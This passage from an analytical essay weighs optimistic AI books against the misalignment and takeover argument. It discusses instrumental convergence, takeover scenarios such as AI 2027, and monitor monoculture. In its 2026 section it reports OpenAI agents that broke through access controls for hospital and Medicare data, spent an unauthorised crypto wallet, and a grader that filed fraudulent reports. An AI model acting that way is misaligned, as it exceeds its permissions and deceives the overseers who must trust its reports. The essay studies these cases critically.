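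Hoffman could say that this is consistent with his view, because he objects to governments freezing a technology, not to a company briefly slowing its own work. The distinction is real, but a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to slow down only a little. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by about 9% in that time.

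## Would AI be part of humanity and so no rival to it?

Hoffman's plan treats people and AI as separate, with people testing, correcting and sometimes withdrawing the machines. Kurzweil, however, expects in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that people will connect AI to their brains, and Agüera y Arcas argues in *What Is Intelligence?* that AI already belongs to a larger human whole. If either is right, people who fear that AI will defeat humanity are wrong to treat the two as separate sides.

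### Kurzweil's reasons for optimism

Kurzweil's chapter on perils covers three risks from superintelligent AI: misuse by the people who operate it, outer misalignment and inner misalignment, according to a 2025 review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A LessWrong reviewer mostly liked the book in 2024, but complained that Kurzweil never addresses the arguments from people such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom that the danger is grave.

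In his Time article, Kurzweil reasons roughly as follows:

1. People won't be able to follow most of a superintelligent AI's decisions. If a Go program far above the human level explained its moves, even the best player in the world wouldn't entirely grasp them without some "cybernetic enhancement".
2. Human thought will change too. In the 2030s, brain–computer interfaces will add a nonbiological part to it. That part will grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, so by the late 2030s thought will be largely nonbiological.
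3. The distinction between humans and AI is therefore too unstable to serve as the basis of safety.
4. Each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market, which gives developers strong incentives to make AI beneficial.
5. AI is growing out of an economy that people and machines already share. It will reflect human values because, in an important sense, it will be us.
6. The most important safeguard is therefore to protect and improve human governance and social institutions.

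He gives a good example of how unclear "human control" can be. If people authorise an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, they have to decide how much discretion to give it, and an AI general enough to stop the attack could also launch one.

Kurzweil also concedes that a race for superintelligence would make developers more likely to neglect alignment. He expects military powers to have strong incentives to race, because superintelligence could be decisive in war and very profitable. He adds that usefully restricting any fundamental AI capability is very difficult. By 2024, every major military power except China had declined to endorse the campaign against autonomous weapons, and China later clarified that it wanted a ban only on their use.

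This concession weakens his point about the market. In an arms race, an important customer is a government that wants to win, which may accept a risk that a household would refuse. Kurzweil also relies on customers to reject bad AI, though he expects that nobody will understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions. He could answer that patients judge medicines by their results without understanding the chemistry. But customers can only judge faults that show up in the results, and an AI's hidden aims might not. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so because of its own tests, before any customer could object.

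### The decade before the merger

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach the human level by 2029, when it will be able to do any mental task an intelligent person can. By his dates, thought becomes largely nonbiological eight to ten years later. He puts the Singularity, his term for the full merger of human and artificial intelligence, at around 2045. So for most of a decade, very capable AI would exist while most human thinking still took place in unaided brains. Something other than the merger would have to keep people safe during that time.

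Meanwhile, even if the growth METR measured slowed to one doubling a year, the tasks AI can complete would become about 500 times longer in nine years. The misalignment argument concerns the first system able to defeat humanity, and at that rate such a system could easily arrive before most people had merged with AI.

McCluskey noticed a similar problem in *Genesis*, where Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie are cautiously optimistic about brain–computer interfaces. He thinks they either expect too much from the interfaces or underrate how fast AI is advancing. An implant requires clinical trials, regulatory approval and surgery, whereas a company can update its AI overnight. The LessWrong reader complained that Kurzweil doesn't address the legal obstacles to his medical predictions in general, and brain implants would face those obstacles too.

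One of Kurzweil's two possible replies is that the merger will start sooner. The Cato Institute's reviewer takes him to mean that people will begin connecting their brains directly to digital technology by the end of this decade. But the first few patients with implants would not make AI part of humanity or protect everyone else.

The other reply is that the merger has already begun in a looser sense, since Kurzweil writes that "we are already a human-machine civilization". People do rely on machines for much of their thinking. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, gives a way to judge how far this has gone, with five levels of integration between humans and AI:

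| Level | What it means | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The person could drop the AI without changing any mental habits | Current tools |
| Scaffolding | AI organises information, while the person sets goals and judges results | Common |
| Recurrent coupling | Person and AI develop stable routines that depend on each other | Emerging |
| Partial integration | Shared records make the future of each depend on their joint history | Possible with some AI agents |
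| Full cognitive integration | Both maintain and revise the same representations, under the person's goals and values | Not established |

Kurzweil's argument requires something like the last level, because only there would the person's values govern the combined system. Shi points out that a navigation system can become indispensable to a driver and still be an external aid. A driver who can't find the way home without it depends on it more, but has no more influence over its goals, if it has any.

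The gap would close if human-level AI were delayed until 2040 and the interfaces arrived on time, but so far AI has advanced much faster than the interfaces.

### What a merger would and wouldn't solve

If the merger did come in time, it would clearly help safety in one way, by addressing the premise about testing. An enhanced Go player might be able to follow the program's explanation, and enhanced engineers might understand an AI that baffles engineers today.

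It wouldn't settle what the nonbiological part of a person wants. Suppose that in some year the two parts of a person's thinking are equal in size, and that the nonbiological part then doubles every year while the biological part stays the same. After *t* years the biological share is

1 / (1 + 2*ᵗ*).

That is about 3% after five years and 0.1% after ten. The person's values would survive only if the other 99.9% shared them. If engineers trained that part of the person's mind as they train AI today, it could develop inner misalignment.

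Kurzweil sees part of this problem. He asks where human decision-making will be when people think largely with nonbiological systems, and he concludes that AI has to be "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing". A safety writer would agree. If so, people need to solve alignment before they merge with AI, so the merger can't be the solution.

### "But which of us?"

Kurzweil had already argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reflect human values because it would be us. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) asked, "But which of us?" He answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later if the wealthy and powerful allowed it. He feared a society in which people differed more in intelligence from each other than they do from their pets. He also pointed out that the builders of nuclear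 weapons are "us" too, and nobody concludes that those weapons need no regulation.

Hibbard was puzzled that the 2005 book described dangerous scenarios for genetic engineering and tiny robots but not for AI. Kurzweil's newer book improves on this by including misalignment among the dangers. Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that no purely technical strategy could work against a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one's safeguards. Hibbard replied that engineers should design the greater intelligence not to *want* to get around them. This is close to Byrnes's later view that safeguards work only if the machine approves of them.

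Hibbard's question applies to values as well as people. Even the praise for Nazis in Betley and colleagues' experiments reflected something human. An AI's human origins make it likely to understand human values, but don't determine which of them it will act on.

That leaves institutions, which Kurzweil considers the main safeguard. His example is nuclear weapons. When he was young, most people around him thought nuclear war almost inevitable, but humanity has refrained from it, and the number of active warheads has fallen from about 64,000 in 1986 to about 9,400. This is evidence that institutions can contain a terrible technology. But warheads, unlike a misaligned AI, can't plan, and people have always decided whether to launch them. Agüera y Arcas draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He thinks a nuclear exchange could happen tomorrow through one mad act or one mistake,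 and finds it appalling that humanity hasn't disarmed.

### AI as the next evolutionary transition

Agüera y Arcas argues for joining humans and AI in the last chapter of *What Is Intelligence?*, which is free online as Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*. He thinks the joining has already begun, so his argument doesn't depend on brain implants.

Agüera y Arcas borrows the idea of a "major evolutionary transition" from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, smaller things that could once reproduce independently combine into a larger thing that reproduces only as a whole. The parts divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. For example, bacteria-like cells combined into the complex cells of plants and animals, and single cells combined into bodies. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution, which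 joined people to engines. He argues that AI joins people to electronic predictors that will soon outnumber human brains.

He also rejects the idea that superintelligence lies ahead, because he thinks "humanity is already collectively superintelligent", though individuals are only "smart-ish". In one study, most people couldn't correctly say where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they owned one. Nobody invents an aeroplane or a city alone. He sees language models as compressed versions of this collective intelligence, so to him they *are* human intelligence, whether or not they resemble individual humans.

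Viewing intelligence as collective usefully corrects stories in which a single brilliant machine outwits a single human. AI would have to outplan companies, armies and scientific communities, which is much harder. But this view doesn't refute the premise that someone will build an AI that can do this. A large team of AI agents could also have collective intelligence, and could exchange information much faster than people do. Agüera y Arcas himself expects AIs to run orders of magnitude faster than nervous systems and communicate at nearly the speed of light.

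People could belong to a superintelligent collective and still be harmed by what it does, because intelligent collectives don't always look after their members. Agüera y Arcas complains, for example, that humanity has so far failed to take the obvious actions against nuclear war and climate change.

### Would AI need people?

Before the book, Agüera y Arcas gave a more direct reason for thinking AI would not turn on people. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay he wrote with Richards and colleagues, argues that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, raw materials and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. He and his co-authors therefore expect mutualism, which benefits both sides, rather than competition.

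This argument engages with instrumental convergence, because it treats people as one of the resources an AI would have reason to keep. Richards and colleagues say they would change their minds if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres all ran without human workers, because a superintelligent AI might then decide that people were unnecessary and kill them. They think automating all of this would take a long time, partly because robots were improving more slowly than software, and that people would have a chance to intervene at each major step.

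Prominent safety writers don't seem to have answered *What Is Intelligence?* at length. The fullest response to the 2023 essay came from an undergraduate on LessWrong, who accepted that AI needs people for now but argued that countries have economic and military reasons to give AI more and more authority over their infrastructure. The student considered the danger real whether full automation takes 15 years or 150, and added that an AI that kept people alive only because they were useful would still have taken control of the future.

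Those are good replies. An AI that protects people as a means to its goals will protect them only until it finds a better means. People could refuse each step towards automation, but every step would probably save somebody money. A capable AI might also hold back until the last step, since it would know how much it still depended on human workers.

Richards and colleagues' second argument comes from the history of life. They note that most extinctions have causes other than greater intelligence. When plants diversified in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks more intelligent species naturally kill off less intelligent ones. But it is also a good example of what Soares means by dying "as a side effect", because the plants would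 have killed the animals without any hostility towards them or need to hunt them.

### What happens to the parts

Biologists' accounts of earlier evolutionary transitions give little reason to think that joining a larger whole is safe for the parts. *Human societal development*, a paper on whether human society is becoming an organism, describes how units that once lived independently become parts of a new individual. The ants in a colony, for example, are arguably like the cells of a body.

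Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, thinks a transition could join people and AI into a larger whole. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey 2023) explains why what is good for such a whole can be bad for its parts. Rainey writes that the whole can function only if its parts do, so it tightly constrains them. Cells in a body stop dividing when the body's development requires it, and a cell that keeps dividing then may start a cancer.

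He describes an experiment that shows how selection on a whole can change which of its parts survive. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. The two kinds were nearly identical, but the green ones grew slightly faster. Every two days, for 35 rounds, the researchers picked 30 wells, used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones, and threw the rest away. When they picked wells at random, green bacteria took over every well. When they picked the wells closest to yellow, an even mix of red and green, both kinds survived.

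The red bacteria were the weaker partner, and they survived because selection acted on the pair. Humans might similarly survive alongside a faster-growing AI if the world rewarded combinations of the two. But the red bacteria survived only because the researchers wanted yellow. If they had wanted green, the same procedure would have eliminated the red ones sooner. So being part of a larger system wouldn't ensure people's safety, which would depend on what that system rewards.

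Rainey's own scenario isn't very reassuring either. Parents would pass copies of their AI's algorithms to their children's devices, so families would inherit an AI along with their genes. Selection would then favour the families whose people and AI reproduced best together, and the two would become more dependent on each other. He worries that somebody could engineer such a transition for malevolent purposes, since a society could require people to carry the devices. The transition would also take many human generations, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, so like Kurzweil's merger it would probably come too late.

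Agüera y Arcas recognizes that partners can fare badly. In the Antikythera chapter he asks whether humans domesticated wheat or wheat domesticated humans, and cites the anthropologist James C. Scott on how farming damaged people's health and freedom for thousands of years. He adds that nobody considers battery chickens big winners just because there are many of them, and in a footnote he mentions bees that die to defend the hive. Farmers depend on the chickens, which suggests that being depended on guarantees survival at most, and not a life that anyone would choose.

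He also shows how earlier transitions have made people vulnerable. A nuclear explosion high above the United States could destroy most of its electronics. The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, wouldn't notice, and the Americans of 1924 would have coped, but Americans today would quickly die in large numbers. He concludes that "dependency is vulnerability". People who could no longer manage without AI would be vulnerable in the same way.

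He would answer that people today live longer and easier lives than their ancestors because of the same transitions. That is true, and is the best evidence for his view. But by his own account, most people escaped serfdom and misery only in the last century or two, after thousands of years of farming. Workers also had to organise to get their share of the gains from industry. They had some bargaining power because factories needed them, and they might have much less in an economy where AI does the work.

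### Does a dangerous AI need a single goal?

Later in the chapter, Agüera y Arcas ranks rogue AI well below nuclear war and climate change as an existential risk. He argues that the fear of rogue AI rests on a mistaken view of intelligence as the relentless maximisation of some quantity. He concedes that if this view were correct, people would be right to expect extinction.

His evidence includes experiments from 1969 by the psychologist Amos Tversky. People chose between gambles in which the prize rose from $4 to $5 while the chance of winning fell a little faster. Between neighbouring gambles they generally took the larger prize, but between the two extremes they preferred the better chance. So they might prefer B to A and C to B, yet A to C. If a single number *V* measured how much they valued each gamble, then

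*V*(A) < *V*(B) < *V*(C) < *V*(A),

which is impossible. Agüera y Arcas generalises this. Anything that always moves towards higher value can never come back to where it started, but ants, people and companies go round in loops all the time. He concludes that none of them is maximising a single value.

The gambles do show that people are inconsistent, but the general claim about loops is wrong for anything that plans ahead. A robot vacuum cleaner that maximises the dust it collects in a month will return to its charger every evening, travelling in a loop while its total keeps rising. Safety writers worry about planners of this kind, which accept a worse position now for a better result later.

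The misalignment argument doesn't depend on AI being a perfect maximiser. Humans have many competing goals and have still driven other species to extinction. The undergraduate who answered the 2023 essay gives the example of grizzly bears, which once lived where Los Angeles now stands.

Agüera y Arcas instead pictures an ant walking on a tent. The tent's edges are the ways to die, such as starving or overheating, and the ant can wander freely as long as it stays away from them. Greater intelligence makes the tent bigger. This attractive picture of animal life isn't comforting when applied to AI. Anything that lasts has to avoid its own destruction, so the first subgoal that instrumental convergence predicts appears here without any maximising. Beyond that, he writes, "Anything goes, as long as it doesn't kill you." A smarter creature has more freedom, so its behaviour should be harder to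 predict.

He could reply that AI didn't evolve to survive and has, as he puts it, no "obligate drives" of its own. Hawkins made a similar argument, and Byrnes's answer about machines with a job to do applies here too.

His retelling of the paperclip story also covers only the popular version. He sensibly objects to Bostrom's early proposal to give a superintelligence one clear top goal, but advising developers against a single goal doesn't help much if they can't reliably install any goal.

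### Courts and auditors for machines

He has since proposed something more practical. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, predict a society of billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, instead of one godlike machine. The usual method of alignment is to have people rate a model's answers and train it to favour the ones they like. They think this resembles a parent correcting a child and can't work for billions of agents. They prefer "institutional alignment", which would give AIs defined roles. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have such roles, whoever fills them. A government AI could audit a company's hiring software, and an AI in one branch of government could check an AI in another.

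This is a better answer to the misalignment argument than symbiosis, because it doesn't assume that every agent will be good. It also adds some of the detail missing from Kurzweil's appeal to institutions. Evans and colleagues want people to hold roles in these institutions alongside the machines and insist that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

Evans and colleagues report that when developers rewarded models only for accurate reasoning, the models' reasoning began to include arguments between several points of view, although nobody had trained them to do this. They present this as good news about how intelligence works, and in this case it probably is. It is also another example of training that produces behaviour nobody asked for, which shows why auditors would be necessary.

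The auditors' value depends on how different they are from one another and from the systems they check. Suppose three AI auditors each miss 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous plan in a thousand gets past all three, but if they are copies of the same model and miss the same plans, one in ten does. Agüera y Arcas warns in his book that an intelligence becomes less intelligent as it turns into a monoculture. A trillion agents built on a handful of companies' models could be such a monoculture.

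## Do the books treat loss of control as science fiction?

Some optimists link the fear of losing control of AI to science fiction. Kass partly blames films for a general gloom about the future. Hoffman refers to the danger by names taken from films. Lee and Chen wrote their own science fiction as an alternative to the frightening kind, and they blame people for most of the trouble in their stories.

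### Kass on the roots of gloom

In "Deconstructing Dystopia", a section of his introduction, Kass asks why so many people think human life is getting worse when most measures of it have improved. In some rich countries, such as the United States and Germany, as many as 70% of people expect the next generation to have a harder life.

Kass traces people's expectation of disaster back to evolution. An ancestor who heard a rustle in the grass was safer assuming it was a predator than assuming it was the wind. Films and books exploit this wariness. Kass lists *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *The Hunger Games*, and can think of few hopeful ones besides *Star Trek*. News coverage adds to the effect, because a plane crash can fill the headlines for weeks while a new malaria vaccine gets little coverage. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists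 call the availability heuristic, so they come to expect disaster. Kass compares progress to riding a gondola up a mountain. When the wind swings the car, the passengers feel they are going backwards, but anyone watching from a distance can see that it is climbing.

This is a good explanation of why people are wrong about poverty or death rates, because figures show that they are wrong. By Kass's count, one person in four lived in extreme poverty two decades ago, and fewer than one in ten does today. There is no such figure for the risk of losing control of AI. Until someone shows that people overrate that risk, there is no mistake for psychology to explain. Kass doesn't claim otherwise in the introduction, where he explains pessimism in general, and he later gives misaligned superintelligence its own section.

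His main historical example also fits this danger poorly. The Black Death killed nearly half of Europe's population, and Kass describes how the surviving peasants, suddenly in demand, won higher wages and more freedom. He concludes that what felt like collapse was the start of renewal. But the benefits went to the survivors, and the misalignment argument concerns a catastrophe that might leave no survivors, or survivors with no say in what happens next.

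A fear can also come from fiction and be justified. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made real atomic bombs possible. Wells wrongly imagined that the bombs would go on exploding for weeks, but he was right that they could destroy cities.

### Do stories make disasters seem likelier?

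Kass's suspicion of stories has experimental support. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the second group gave it about three times the probability. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

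Safety writers tell detailed stories too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Sable, an AI that escapes and starts a pandemic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows the invention of superhuman AI month by month. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

Such stories can feel more convincing than they should, because each added detail makes them more vivid but less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening.

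Yudkowsky and Soares defend Sable's story as one illustration of how a takeover could go, not as a prediction. They think the ending is easier to predict than the route, just as you can be sure that a strong chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their scenario to the war games in which the US military plays out a conflict over Taiwan. They found that writing down the whole sequence exposed questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let everyone check later who was right. Kokotajlo's rougher 2021 scenario got many things wrong but anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

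The chess comparison is a fair reply to someone who finds a hole in one step of Sable's plan, because there may be other plans. Suppose there were 20 independent routes to a takeover, each with a 3% chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. But the routes aren't independent, because they all require a misaligned AI capable enough to try. If the chance of anyone building such an AI is 10%, the chance of a takeover can't exceed 10%, however many routes there are. So the stories can show what a takeover might involve, but its probability depends on the premises about training and testing.

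The availability heuristic can also produce too little fear. American homeowners buy more flood insurance after a flood, and many let it lapse within a few years as the memory fades. There has never been an AI takeover, so people have no examples to draw on apart from films. Kass's own explanation therefore gives some reason to expect them to underrate the danger. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

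### Killer robots

Hoffman gives an opinion on the danger, but he usually describes it as it appears in films. When McCarty Carino asked him about precaution, he said the doomers' worry "could be killer robots", and then weighed "Terminator killer robots" against the risk of a much worse pandemic.

In the same interview, Hoffman recalled that people had also expected the printing press, electricity and mainframe computers to destroy human agency. "The only real discussion is, is this time uniquely different?" he said. Safety writers answer that it is, because an AI system could make plans of its own and a printing press can't. Hoffman said this time could be different because people can learn from earlier transitions and handle this one better. He didn't discuss whether a machine might plan against them.

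Film names are convenient in a short radio interview, and Hoffman isn't alone in using them. Urban Lehner, whose Asia Times review complained that *Superagency* never settles how serious the danger is, also called that danger a "Terminator scenario." Everybody understands the name at once, but it suggests features that the misalignment argument doesn't need, so a reader who finds those features silly may think the argument is silly too.

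The misalignment argument doesn't require malice, because instrumental convergence is enough. It doesn't require consciousness, because a program can find and use a password whether or not it has any experiences. It doesn't require robot bodies either, because a program with an internet connection can send money, give people instructions and break into computers that already control machinery.

The films' plots resemble the misalignment argument more than their robots do. In *Terminator 2*, the defence computer Skynet starts a nuclear war after its operators panic and try to switch it off. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL turns on the astronauts after reading their lips and learning that they may disconnect him. Both machines have a job to do and treat the off switch as an obstacle, as Russell's coffee robot does. The film-makers added self-awareness and menace for dramatic effect.

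### What *AI 2041* predicts

In his Next Big Idea Club summary of *AI 2041*, Lee calls the book he wrote with Chen "scientific fiction" because its stories use only technologies that are likely to be feasible within 20 years. He complains that science fiction too often depends on impossible technologies, such as time travel and self-conscious robots.

Chen gave a further reason in an interview with Spry, in *New sci-fi anthology 'AI 2041' presents hopeful realities of artificial intelligence*. He had seen enough dystopias, and thought people have to imagine a good future before they can create it. He wanted to show why people should build AI as "a helper rather than terminator". Like Kass, he traced the fear of AI to psychology. He called it a "projection of hostility" onto the unknown and compared it to the Crusades and the Cold War. But he also thought some of the anxiety came from AI itself,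 including the difficulty of explaining what it does.

*How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (Lee, 2021), an extract from *AI 2041*, puts an "AI-driven apocalypse" among the projections that are "usually speculative or exaggerated". His reason, in a passage that readers have posted on Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, is that AI is unlikely to match human intelligence in every way by 2041. It would first need creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, emotions and consciousness, among other things, and he thinks these would probably take a dozen more breakthroughs as large as deep learning. Researchers had made only one in more than sixty years, so he thought they were unlikely to make twelve in twenty.

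Lee engages with the premise that someone will build AI that plans better than humans, and he gives a reason that anyone can check. He is also right that faster computers alone wouldn't be enough.

Lee's confidence depends almost entirely on how many breakthroughs are necessary, and he puts the number at twelve without giving a way to count them. If breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average of one every sixty years, the chance of twelve in twenty years is practically zero, but the chance of at least one is about 28%.

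Events since 2021 suggest that Lee set the number too high. He wrote that AI "learns one problem at a time", but a single language model now writes code, answers legal questions and plans research. He also listed reasoning as a missing ability, but GPT-6 Astra's hacking requires a good deal of it. Much of this progress came from making deep-learning systems larger and training them in new ways. AI may still lack emotions and consciousness, but it doesn't need either to plan better than people. Lee's forecast was also only for 2041, and an AI that arrived in 2045 would be just as dangerous.

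### People as the threat, and one app

In the introduction to *AI 2041*, Lee lists biased AI, deepfakes, privacy violations, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. He blames them on "humans who use AI maliciously or carelessly", not on AI itself. The story set in Munich is the clearest example. Penguin, the book's British publisher, describes the story's threat as the revenge plot of a rogue quantum computer scientist.

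Lee takes this kind of danger seriously. He warns of drones that could serve as a "$1,000 political assassin". At a public event that Parsons (2021) describes in *Twenty Years From Now*, Lee said it was probably too late to ban autonomous weapons completely, and he feared that only a catastrophe would shock the world into regulating them. But in *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, Robbins (2021) says Lee and Chen leave out an obvious human threat, a corrupt ruler who uses AI to watch and control everyone.

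By contrast, the opening story, "The Golden Elephant", shows an AI causing harm that its designers didn't intend. A family in Mumbai signs up for an insurance programme whose apps nudge customers towards better habits. The teenage daughter, Nayana, likes a classmate named Sahej, whom other pupils take for a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's old caste system. Nobody told the programme to enforce caste, but it has learned to associate Sahej's background with higher risk, so it gets in the way of the romance. Lee's note to the story explains that AI can cause such harm by pursuing a goal single-mindedly.

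This is outer misalignment on a small scale. Lee applies the same idea to social media, where he says AI pursues clicks and revenue with "a maniacal focus". So *AI 2041* contains a good popular explanation of how an AI's goal can differ from what people want. Lee doesn't ask what such an app would do if it could plan better than its owners, presumably because he doesn't expect an app to be able to.

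In the extract, he also says that household and factory robots will become "self-replicating, self-repairing" and partly self-designing, which he presents as a way to make goods cheaper. Hawkins fears self-replication far more than intelligence.

Lee's general remedy is engineering. He points out that when people discovered electricity could kill, they invented the circuit breaker instead of banning electricity. That approach is sensible for leaks of private data, one of the problems he has in mind. It would be less reliable against a system with a reason to get around its safeguards, as Byrnes argued about automatic brakes.

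### The agents of 2026

When Lee and Chen wrote, examples of loss of control came mostly from films or theory. Since then, AI agents have done things that nobody authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October 2026. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, and most were from May or June.

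In one case, an OpenAI model working on a research task tried to get hospital data from a government website. When the site blocked its request, the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, but the model continued. In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete its task. Its reasoning was that the wallet's details were public and the funds "effectively abandoned".

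In June, an agent also broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. It is unclear whether this is one of the 19 cases.

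These agents fit the theory better than they fit the films. None needed a body, and nothing suggests that they hated anyone. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz sees such behaviour in OpenAI's models as an early form of instrumental convergence, because the models get around restrictions to finish their assigned tasks. He also praises OpenAI for pausing internal use of its models so it could build new safeguards, and for describing the problem in detail.

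Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, suggested that OpenAI's agents might have behaved this way because training had rewarded them for cheating. Forlini quotes him as saying, "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway". In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the work didn't consistently mark the break-in as a problem. In the October case, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

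These incidents are still far from a takeover. The agents were trying to get statistics or finish a test, and they were following an assignment, however badly. In the hospital, wallet and Medicare cases, there is no sign that an agent tried to gain lasting power or to stop anyone from switching it off. The damage was small. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). People could still change both the machines and the rules afterwards. OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring, and Australia announced a regulator with the power to fine AI companies.

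Kass could reasonably complain about the coverage. One Fortune headline, on Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), featured an agent that had removed its "obligation to be subservient", which sounds like a line from a film. Nineteen cases is also very few compared with the enormous number of tasks such agents carry out.

But OpenAI can publish only the cases it has found. All four that it added in October happened in June, and it didn't learn of three of them until August or September. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach only in September. The models in the hospital and wallet cases wrote down their doubts as they worked, so anyone who looked could have found the evidence. An agent trying to hide its actions would presumably take longer to catch.

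## Do the books treat extinction risk as a distraction from nearer problems?

Mollick, Kahn, and Diamandis and Kotler all mention extinction risk, then ask readers to worry mainly about something else. Mollick focuses on problems his readers can do something about, Kahn on problems AI already causes, and Diamandis and Kotler on human weaknesses.

A book about AI at work doesn't have to cover extinction. But researchers have now tested two of the factual claims used to justify leaving it out: that talk of extinction makes people feel helpless, and that it draws attention away from nearer harms.

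### Mollick's small catastrophes

Mollick explains alignment early in *Co-Intelligence* with the example of a paperclip-making machine, which he credits to Bostrom. *Living and working with AI*, a reader's notes on the book, gives the lesson as AI having no particular reason to follow human ethics. The notes also list Yudkowsky as a critic of AI, so Mollick apparently mentions him.

At the end of the book, Mollick describes four possible futures:

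1. AI stops improving.
2. AI improves slowly.
3. AI keeps improving exponentially.
4. AI becomes a "machine god" and human dominance ends.

He thinks the second and third are more likely than the fourth, and describes them as "a world where AI is ubiquitous, but very much in human control". He thinks people who focus only on superintelligence, whether they fear it or look forward to it, overlook the choices they would have in such a world. He would rather they worried about "many small catastrophes" than one giant one.

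Mollick says little about extinction risk because he considers it very uncertain and thinks dwelling on it takes away people's sense of agency. The second reason has some force. A teacher can decide how pupils use AI for homework but not whether OpenAI trains its next model. Readers who conclude that only a few executives' decisions matter may neglect their own.

But the third future can turn into the fourth. If AI keeps improving exponentially, it will pass the human level unless something stops it. The growth METR has measured since 2024 fits the third future much better than the first two. The misalignment argument raises the question of whether people would stay in control, and Mollick takes the answer for granted when he describes the third future.

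Uncertainty is also a weak reason to ignore a danger this large. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on judging extreme risks, discusses a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. The paper's title suggests the reply that the bigger a possible disaster is, the lower the bar should be for taking it seriously, just as people insure their houses even though most never burn down.

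### Does the subject leave people helpless?

*Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* accepts that a business book can't cover everything, but rejects Mollick's point about agency. The reviewer is probably Darren McKee, who wrote *Uncontrollable*, a popular book about superintelligence. This is inferred from a comment that compares Mollick's narration of his audiobook with the reviewer's narration of their own book.

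The reviewer argues that discussing extinction risk can move people to act. Mollick urges readers to get involved in smaller AI issues so that other people don't decide their future for them. Much the same companies and complications lie behind the larger danger, so the reviewer doesn't see why getting involved should be empowering in one case and disempowering in the other. Someone could reasonably write a book about air pollution and wildfires that leaves out climate change, but it would be odd to leave it out because the subject is disempowering.

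That comparison works well because burning fossil fuels contributes to both air pollution and climate change, so a reader who acts on one also acts on the other. In *Uncontrollable*, McKee uses Mollick's argument about agency to opposite effect. He writes that small groups are making the important decisions about superintelligence, and that if readers don't engage with the issues, "they will decide your future for you".

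Some people do react as Mollick fears. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes an online post by someone who was "genuinely terrified" after following experts on AI risk and panicked about dying young. One post can't show how common this reaction is.

But nearer problems can make people feel helpless too. In interviews for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), many people said AI helped them do more, but they rarely felt they had gained any power over its effects on society. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about those effects.

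Mollick's best support comes from campaigners who take extinction seriously. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people act on AI, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

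Jobs did best on average, and children also did well. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.
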